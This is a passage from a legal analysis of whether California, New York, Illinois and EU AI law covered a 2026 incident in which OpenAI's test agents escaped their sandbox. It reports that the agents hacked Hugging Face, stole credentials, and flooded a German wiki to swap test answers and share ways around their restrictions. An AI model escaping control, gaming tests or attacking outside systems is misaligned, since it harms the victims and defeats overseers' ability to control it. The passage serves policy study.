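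The governor's office answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", a claim the text only partly supports. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This duty does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and Cal OES has no general power to widen that definition by regulation, so the Legislature would have to change it.

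State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion.

Attorney General Rob Bonta took a different course from Cal OES. In August he announced a formal investigation of the intrusion, and on 29 September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He could use the subpoena to ask what OpenAI's managers knew and how they responded to the warnings in May and June.

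In mid-November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) sets out the central allegation, that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the suit attributes the attack on Hugging Face to the lack of safeguards. Bonta also calls the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old civil claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares. The claim does not depend on whether OpenAI had to file a report, and SB 53 expressly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. Bonta still has to prove his allegations,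 but the suit shows that Snow's answer on reporting did not end the matter.

### Duties that apply without a reportable incident

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company's response to critical safety incidents. The company decides most of the content but must then comply with it. A breach carries the same penalty as a failure to report, up to $1 million. For a regulator, a breach may be an easier case than the deception category because it requires no injury and no finding about a model's purposes.

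The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has not followed the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each area. The Midas Project found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

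OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, and described the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That answer is reasonable for hacking, because OpenAI published a rating under the older framework, giving Astra the highest level, "critical". The answer is much weaker for loss of control, which the older framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project.

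OpenAI could also argue that it assigned the tiers internally and promised only to make the assessments. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and their results, when it releases a new model. Each release should therefore have come with a summary of any loss-of-control assessment OpenAI made under its framework, and if it made none, it seems to have broken its own commitment. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million.

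Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are also confidential. This is the part of SB 53 best suited to a model like OpenAI's research prototype, which needed no release document because it never reached the public. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that does few assessments has few summaries to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a reporting duty, without minimum standards for the assessments, gives companies a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

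A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI's July description of its test environment as "highly isolated" is an obvious statement to scrutinize, since its August report described a trade-off between security and usefulness. To win a case over that phrase, the attorney general would have to show that it concerned catastrophic risk and was materially misleading. OpenAI would answer that it was still investigating and believed what it said. The ban would more clearly cover a false claim that the company had followed its framework.

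SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. A member of OpenAI's safety staff who saw the warnings in May and had reasonable grounds to report them could have used these protections without first deciding whether a critical safety incident had occurred.

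### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied to the events of 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

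| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Incident definition | Four categories | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
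| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. Arnold and Llerena say the states define a critical safety incident identically, and the official texts confirm this. A repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion in 2027 would therefore raise the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk in each state. The shorter deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition.

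In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait for its investigation to end. If these rules had applied to the intrusion, and it had qualified as a reportable incident, OpenAI's report would have been due no later than 23 July, three days after it identified its own agents as the attackers. California's deadline was 4 August.

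Unlike California, New York lets the office that administers its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, make rules to carry it out. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask for reports of near misses, although a developer might object that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition.

The main addition in Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the act as the first state law to require an independent third-party audit. From 2028, the auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and must assess the company's internal controls. METR agreed not to examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards,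 whereas an Illinois auditor would have to report whether the company had substantially complied with its safety duties. The developer could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the intrusion?

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion, given the "multiple state pathways" that could trigger it. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, so the claim is worth checking against the text.

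SB 1047 would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by one of four means, two of which describe the Hugging Face intrusion well. One is a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and OpenAI's agents went far beyond their assigned targets. The other is the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which is a fair description of agents reaching the internet from an isolated test environment. Neither requires deception or injury. The reporting duty also had no exclusion for evaluations, although other parts of the bill made allowances for them.

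Wiener is therefore right that the bill covered more kinds of reportable incident. But each kind also required an increased risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or something comparably severe. The damage threshold was lower than SB 53's $1 billion, and the increase in risk did not have to be "material", but this requirement is still the same kind of obstacle that Arnold and Llerena found in SB 53.

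SB 1047's wording may be less favourable to Wiener than SB 53's in one respect. SB 53 refers to conduct that "demonstrates" increased risk, which fits an event that reveals an existing danger, whereas SB 1047 required the incident itself to increase the risk. OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion only exposed what its models could already do, and that the risk fell once the company had repaired its controls. Wiener could reply that agents loose on the internet with stolen credentials increase the risk for as long as they remain there. His claim is probably correct, but the text leaves it open to dispute. It also holds only if OpenAI's models were covered by the bill, which applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, and to versions derived from them.

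SB 1047 would have imposed duties on OpenAI even without a reportable incident. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, and to build the means to shut it down promptly. Independent audits would have begun in January 2026. The penalty for a violation that harmed property or led to theft could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

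The 72-hour deadline could also have fallen before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had found the compromise of its internal service by 5 July. If the company already had reason to believe its agents were responsible, and if the compromise counted as an incident, it would have had to report to the attorney general by 8 July. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production machines three days later.

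## Does the EU AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The EU AI Act applies only to a limited extent to a model that its developer has not yet released. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore argue that the Act did not cover the tests in which their agents attacked outside organisations. This argument is strong for OpenAI's research prototype but weak for any model already on sale in the EU. The European Commission has asked both companies for information and may open formal proceedings. It is reportedly considering whether they assessed their models' risks properly, and a case on that ground might succeed even if the tests were exempt.

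### What the research exemption excludes

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" from the Act until the system or model is released. Part of the Act's explanatory preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, applies the exclusion to product-oriented work as well as pure science, so a company preparing a commercial model can rely on it just as a university can. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which marks the changes, shows none to Article 2(8).

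The exemption ends when the developer places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. Under the definitions in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Eduverse's copy of the official text, a developer can place a model on the market even if it charges nothing. Putting into service applies only to AI systems, and means supplying one to a user for first use or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". An agent is a system because it combines a model with software that lets the model act. A company can therefore put an agent into service without selling anything, even though the model inside it has arguably never been placed on the market.

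Article 2(8) also requires exempt research to comply with other EU law. The more natural reading is that the exemption applies only to the AI Act. If OpenAI's agents copied personal data about people in the EU, for example, OpenAI could not use Article 2(8) as a defence under data protection law. A strict reader might also conclude that a developer whose test broke data protection law would lose the exemption from the AI Act, but the Act attaches no such consequence to a breach.

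### Can an escape count as testing in real-world conditions?

The last sentence of Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is certainly operating in the real world. However, Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system:

- "for its intended purpose"
- outside a laboratory or other simulated environment
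- "with a view to" gathering reliable data and verifying that the system conforms to the Act.

An accidental escape probably does not meet this definition, because the words "with a view to" make the developer's purpose part of it. OpenAI's agents left their simulated environment, but OpenAI had not meant them to. The Commission could argue that a hacking evaluation is partly a check on compliance, since the Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. That explains why OpenAI ran the evaluation, but OpenAI still intended to run it in a sandbox.

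A test like AISI's comes closer to meeting the definition, because the tester deliberately gave its agents access to the live internet. Anthropic left a connection open but believed its environment was simulated. Under a definition based on purpose, that belief probably keeps the test outside it, however careless the mistake. Oddly, a developer that loses control of a test then keeps an exemption it might have lost by openly testing on the internet.

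The Commission might try to avoid this result by relying on the ordinary meaning of the phrase. EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly, and the limit on real-world testing seems designed to protect people outside the laboratory. But the definitions in Article 3 apply throughout the Act, so a court would need a good reason to give the phrase a different meaning in Article 2(8).

Even if the Commission won this point, it might gain little. *Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers real-world tests of high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their uses, and a hacking agent is not obviously one of them. Without the exemption, the Commission would still have to find a duty that applied to an unreleased model.

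The Commission could make one further argument. Under Article 3(57), a real-world test does not count as putting a system into service if the test meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60. This could imply that a test that doesn't meet those conditions does count. But the system would still have to meet the definition of putting into service, which includes use in the Union. That would be hard to show if an American company ran the test in the United States for its own researchers.

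### When a model's risk duties begin

Article 3(63) separately excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release from its definition of a general-purpose AI model, and the duties depend on that definition. A developer that lost the exemption for research activity in Article 2(8) could therefore still argue that its prototype was not a general-purpose AI model.

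Recital 97 describes the same carve-out more narrowly. Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the recital refers to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A prototype that also did routine office work would not fit that description. However, the article does not contain the word "sole", and a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

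On the competing view, providers must manage a model's risks throughout its life. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, extends this work to "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Signatories also agree to continue developing a model only if they have determined its systemic risks are acceptable.

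Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, the long first stage of training. The guidelines also require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks if a model reaches 10²⁵ computing operations, or if the provider expects it to. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and a company can cross it months before release. Requiring notice before a model even reaches the threshold would make little sense if the Act applied only after a sale.

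The two views can be reconciled. Pistillo separates whether the Act covers a purely internal model from what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover. On this reading, release brings the model under the Act, and the provider must then be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning. A developer could not dismiss early warnings merely because they arose in training. But the duty would never apply to a model that never reached the market, and the developer alone decides whether to release it.

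### A released model and a prototype in the same test

Sol, the commercial model in the Hugging Face intrusion, belongs to the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI previewed in June and released in July. If customers in the EU could already use Sol when the evaluation began, the exemption no longer applied to it. Even a free preview could count as placing the model on the market, so the date Sol first became available in the EU may matter.

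OpenAI could argue that it tested something different from what it sold, because it had removed the filters and the software that surrounds ChatGPT. That argument is reasonable for the system but weak for the model, since removing an external filter does not change the model's weights. It would be stronger if OpenAI had retrained Sol to refuse fewer requests, because a court would then have to decide whether the retrained version was a new model or a later stage of the same one. On balance, the Act's duties probably applied to Sol.

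The research model, which most of the agents ran on, clearly falls within both Article 2(8) and the carve-out in the definition if OpenAI never intended to release it. The Commission would have a stronger case if it was a "pre-release model", as OpenAI first described it, because releasing the model would open its earlier development to scrutiny. The Commission would also have an argument if the research model and a commercial model came from the same pre-training run, since it could treat them as parts of one lifecycle. Without some such fact, the Act probably did not cover the research model during the test.

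Both models took part in the same evaluation, but the law may require the Commission to examine only the few agents that ran on Sol and leave out most of the agents that carried out the attack.

### An unreleased model that does the company's own work

The position changes if a developer puts an unreleased model to work inside the company, for example to write software or grade other models, because the company can no longer say that the model is used only for research. Companies routinely use unreleased models this way. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and METR estimated in May 2026 that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, according to Pistillo.

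Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use, starting from its words "own use in the Union". If a developer's staff in Dublin use an internal coding agent, the developer has arguably put that system into service. The Act also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign providers and users if a system's output is used in the EU. None of these provisions treats internal systems differently from those on sale.

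Pistillo also applies the Act to the model inside the system. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work, so most internal use involves such a system. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the developer's most capable model.

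There are good textual objections. Article 2 applies to systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. The difference seems deliberate. Pistillo concedes that treating internal use as placing on the market would remove most of the distinction between that term and putting into service.

Recital 97 also contains a sentence that helps developers. Under it, a provider should be free of the duties if it keeps its model to "purely internal processes", as long as nothing it supplies to outsiders depends on that work and the work does not affect people's rights. Pistillo puts this sentence in a footnote, but it is the Act's most direct statement about internal use of a model. It makes the view that the Act covers all internal use difficult to defend.

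The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Act's duties can apply to a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission lists internal use, along with cloud services and chatbots, as an example of placing a model on the market. Under the FAQ's test, the duties might cover an unreleased model that maintains the software behind a commercial chatbot, but probably not one that only summarises staff meetings. The Commission's guidance does not bind the EU courts.

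Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also read the Act as suggesting that internal use is covered, but they are less confident that it will be regulated in practice. Pistillo thinks a careful reading can reconcile the provisions, but Kwon and Casper think companies may avoid their duties because the line between exempt research and everyday use is unclear. They add that a regulator cannot independently find out which models a company uses internally or what those models can do. That problem would remain even if a court adopted Pistillo's reading in full.

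A developer might also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets "scientific" using EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at improving a product or its manufacture. Training a small model to study its internal calculations would qualify, but using an agent to improve the training of the next commercial model would not. OpenAI would also struggle to describe its prototype's conditions as controlled after the agents had taken over other companies' machines.

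The comparison with chemicals has limits. Pistillo acknowledges that science can be very large, as with the particle collider at CERN, and that EU data protection law treats privately funded research and technological development as scientific, a broader definition that developers would prefer. But under recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), any other AI system used for research and development should remain subject to the Act, so a company cannot exempt an ordinary internal agent just by assigning it to researchers.

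### The Commission's powers and its requests for information

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate breaches, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explained. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened before that second date, when both companies were already subject to the duties. The companies could object that a fine would punish conduct that predated the Commission's power to impose it. The Commission could answer that the duties were not new, and that any inadequate assessment still in use after 2 August 2026 was a continuing breach.

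*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and the computers that run it, including any access the provider gives its own employees. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. These powers go well beyond the access OpenAI gave METR. But they apply only to general-purpose AI models, so OpenAI could resist a demand for access to the prototype by citing the same carve-out it would use to deny any breach.

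The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order temporary measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one subject was security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen also mentioned external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

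In Dublin, Virkkunen did not name any companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic and connected the inquiry to their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily given the Commission documents, which it judged insufficient. As Nemko Digital noted, a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

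Lawyers immediately questioned whether the Act applied, and Constantin reported their view that the research exemption excludes testing. That is probably right for an unreleased prototype, but it is too broad as a general rule because the exemption ends with release. Their view also doesn't settle whether a provider adequately assessed the models it was already selling.

### The possible case for inadequate risk assessment

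On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a summary in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources, described as people familiar with the matter, expected proceedings to open in December or perhaps January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In early December, therefore, neither company was known to face formal proceedings under the Act.

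Bloomberg's sources acknowledged the research exemption but said the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the breach would be the provider's failure to identify and reduce a risk it should have recognised, and the intrusion would be evidence of that failure. The Commission had listed loss of control and cyberattacks as systemic risks on 31 July (Fortune, 2026), so OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that the July incidents involved some other kind of risk.

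The theory works best for a model already on the market. If OpenAI was selling Sol in the EU and had to assess the risk that the model would escape control or attack computers, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had taken account of the warnings in May and June, and why it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations so soon after the July repair. Even if a test is exempt, how a company ran it can be evidence of whether the company met a duty that still applies, much as a laboratory accident can show that a manufacturer misunderstood a product it already sells.

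OpenAI's best reply is that the Commission would be regulating research indirectly. If Article 2(8) leaves the design of a test to the developer, the Commission should not be able to punish a badly designed test by calling it a poor risk assessment. OpenAI could add that the product it sold had filters and other protections that the test removed, so its assessment of the product may have been sound. Its later experiments with ChatGPT's instructions and software support that point. This reply is strong against a case based only on the intrusion, but weaker if OpenAI's own documents, which the Commission can request, show that it identified the danger of escape and did little about it.

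The case against Anthropic would be different because its models got online through a mistaken connection. The Commission might find it easier to prove that a developer failed to check a connection than that it failed to predict a new ability, but harder to show that the mistake concerned a systemic risk of the model. Opus 4.7's conduct would help the Commission more than the open connection, because the model identified its target as real and carried on.

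According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place models on the EU market, regardless of where the providers are established. It does not require a victim in the EU. The definition of systemic risk does require a significant impact on the EU market, but that impact can come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. A victim in the EU would therefore strengthen the case but is not essential to it. The victim's location may matter more for the separate duty to report serious incidents.

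The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The 3 percent limit applies to companies with more than €500 million in turnover. A company with €1 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €30 million, far above the maximum under California's SB 53.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company could also ask to see the evidence, subject to protection for confidential information. If the Commission found no grounds for a penalty, it would have to close the case by a formal decision. It could reopen the case if the company had supplied misleading information or the model's systemic risks had changed significantly.

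## The German wiki and the EU duty to report serious incidents

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began to take over DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers, and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI later sent the European Commission an incident report. The AI Act probably did not require that report, because it defines a serious incident by the harm caused, and the agents do not seem to have caused much. The case for a duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion is stronger.

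### What happened to DseWiki

DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE. Willison writes that the agents made their first test edits on 11 May, on a practice page of another wiki, and first posted on DseWiki on 24 May. Anyone could edit DseWiki, so the agents did not have to break in. The news agency AFP reported that they used it to swap answers to test questions and share ways around their restrictions (*EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, Deccan Chronicle).

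At times the agents created about 400 pages a day while an administrator deleted about 100, according to *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* (Hesse, 2026). Estimates of the total range from 15,000 edits to 18,000 posts.

Outsiders made the episode public. Stan (2026) reported in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two researchers found the edits by searching the open web. A team led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published its findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day, but Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew of it weeks earlier.

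OpenAI classified the episode as misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in ways it did not intend. It had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and followed a "traditional security incident response playbook" (quoted in Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for misalignment. OpenAI's label does not settle the legal question, because the AI Act never uses the word misalignment. Euronews (2026) described misalignment as a type of serious incident that companies must report, which goes further than the Act.

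### The duty and the four kinds of harm

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty was already in force when the agents reached DseWiki. Article 55 does not set a deadline in days or say when the time starts to run. The Commission must keep what it receives confidential, and the article does not require the provider to tell the public or the victim.

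Under point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, is serious if it directly or indirectly causes one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- an infringement of duties in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
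- serious harm to the environment or to property.

This definition is much wider than California's. Property damage doesn't have to reach $1 billion to count, and an infringement of rights counts even if nobody is injured. But the incident must lead to one of the four outcomes, so a near miss is not reportable.

The definition of a serious incident concerns AI systems, while Article 55 places the duty on providers of models. A provider may sell one model to thousands of companies that build their own systems on it. On a broad reading, the provider must report serious incidents in any of those systems, even though it may never hear of them. On a narrow reading, it only has to report incidents in systems it runs itself. The word "indirectly" favours the broad reading. The difference mattered little for DseWiki, because OpenAI supplied the models and ran the agents, and an agent is a system.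 It could matter more if someone stole a model's weights, since the theft might not involve any AI system going wrong.

### Was the wiki takeover a serious incident?

Nobody has reported a death or an injury. DseWiki was not critical infrastructure, and its administrator could delete what the agents wrote, so the disruption was reversible.

In the rights category, the most obvious source of an infringement is data protection law, because the EU adopted it to protect a fundamental right. If the agents' posts contained personal data, OpenAI might have broken that law by letting its agents publish them. Hennis, who writes about AI compliance for the training company Future Prep, found no published account of such a breach. OpenAI is better placed to know, since it can examine what its agents posted and where they got it.

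That leaves harm to property. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an incident monitor whose entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) calls the unauthorized control of the website "harm to property". But an AI system generated at least part of the entry, which places the events in 2024, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view. Article 3(49) also requires the harm to be serious, and the entry does not say that it was.

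A better argument would start with the fact that the agents could create pages faster than the administrator was deleting them. A site flooded with 400 new pages a day is of little use to its readers, and a court could treat loss of use as harm to property. But DseWiki had hardly any activity to disrupt. Hennis concludes, probably correctly, that the episode fell far short of serious harm, though he acknowledges that no regulator has ruled on it. The answer could change if the agents did the same to busier sites, and Willison saw hints that they had affected many other wikis.

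### Stolen credentials and copied company data

At Hugging Face, the agents took credentials, private code and a private file from a user's account. Hennis thinks this intrusion fits the Act's reporting rules. However, the four outcomes do not include a cyberattack or data theft as such, so a lawyer would still have to connect the intrusion to one of them.

The rights category would apply most easily if the agents copied personal data. Unlike the other three, it does not contain the word "serious", so on a literal reading even a small breach of data protection law could trigger a report. A regulator might well require some minimum, since otherwise companies would have to report trivial errors. The Act also does not specify who must have committed the infringement. It could be OpenAI, if its agents collected personal data without a legal basis, or Hugging Face, if its security fell short of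 legal requirements.

Business secrets are harder to fit into this category. A password to a company's server may reveal nothing about any individual, and the rules that protect confidential code mainly serve commercial interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, including intellectual property, so one could argue that business secrets fit, but this would stretch a category that seems to have been written with people in mind.

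Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its IT network, which supports a simpler argument for serious harm to property than the copied files do. Lawyers can dispute whether lost secrecy is harm to property at all, since the owner of a copied file still has the original. Machines that their owner can no longer trust and has to rebuild are much closer to damaged property in the ordinary sense, and the scale of the work suggests that the harm was serious. If the Act applied to the models involved, OpenAI would have had good reason to file a report, though the research exemption may exclude the prototype.

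### What the Code of Practice adds

In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a group of independent experts chaired by Samwald, Bengio and Schaake turned Article 55's general duties into specific commitments for signatories such as OpenAI. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadlines for a first report, as listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, depend on what happened:

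| Outcome | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The five-day category has no equivalent in Article 3(49). It may only set a deadline for breaches that also cause one of the Act's four harms, or signatories may have agreed to report serious breaches even if they cause none of those harms. The second interpretation gives the category more effect, and it would cover both the Hugging Face intrusion and a theft of weights. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

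DseWiki does not fit the five-day category well on either interpretation, because the agents wrote on pages open to everyone. The Commission could look instead at how the agents got past OpenAI's own restrictions, but it would have to show that this was a serious breach of security.

A signatory's first report must give the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company may leave gaps if it records what is missing. It must then update the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records for at least five years. It may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, which would suit a case where agents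 had written on dozens of wikis.

Signatories also agree to look for incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, notes that signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give customers and outsiders a clear way to report problems. This partly solves the problem that model providers cannot see inside their customers' systems. In a second article, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) points out that the Code also suggests watching public forums for patterns of use. Someone doing that might have found the posts on DseWiki months before the researchers did.

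The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis cites three measures that require signatories to consider them when they identify systemic risks, reassess their safety framework or update the document that describes a model's risks. Act legal's summary adds a fourth, which requires a report on a serious incident to include any connected patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss can therefore appear in a report but does not require one by itself. If OpenAI regarded the wiki episode as a near miss, it should have asked whether its safety framework was still adequate, but it did not have to report the episode to the Commission.

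A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and a company that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The European Parliament and Council noted in their July 2026 amendments that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. Missing the five-day deadline would therefore be evidence of undue delay, but the Commission would still have to prove a breach of Article 55 itself.

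### High-risk systems have a separate duty

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, which is easy to confuse with the one in Article 55. Providers must report to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred. They generally have 15 days, but only ten for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several member states. Article 73 has no five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

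Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by other EU laws. Until they do, the duty to report has little or nothing to apply to, which is probably why Hennis describes the high-risk rules as not yet live.

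OpenAI could not have owed an Article 73 report for either incident. The agents' activity at DseWiki began before the article applied, and the Hugging Face intrusion ended before it applied. An agent that takes tests or hacks computers is also not obviously a high-risk system.

### When the reporting period starts

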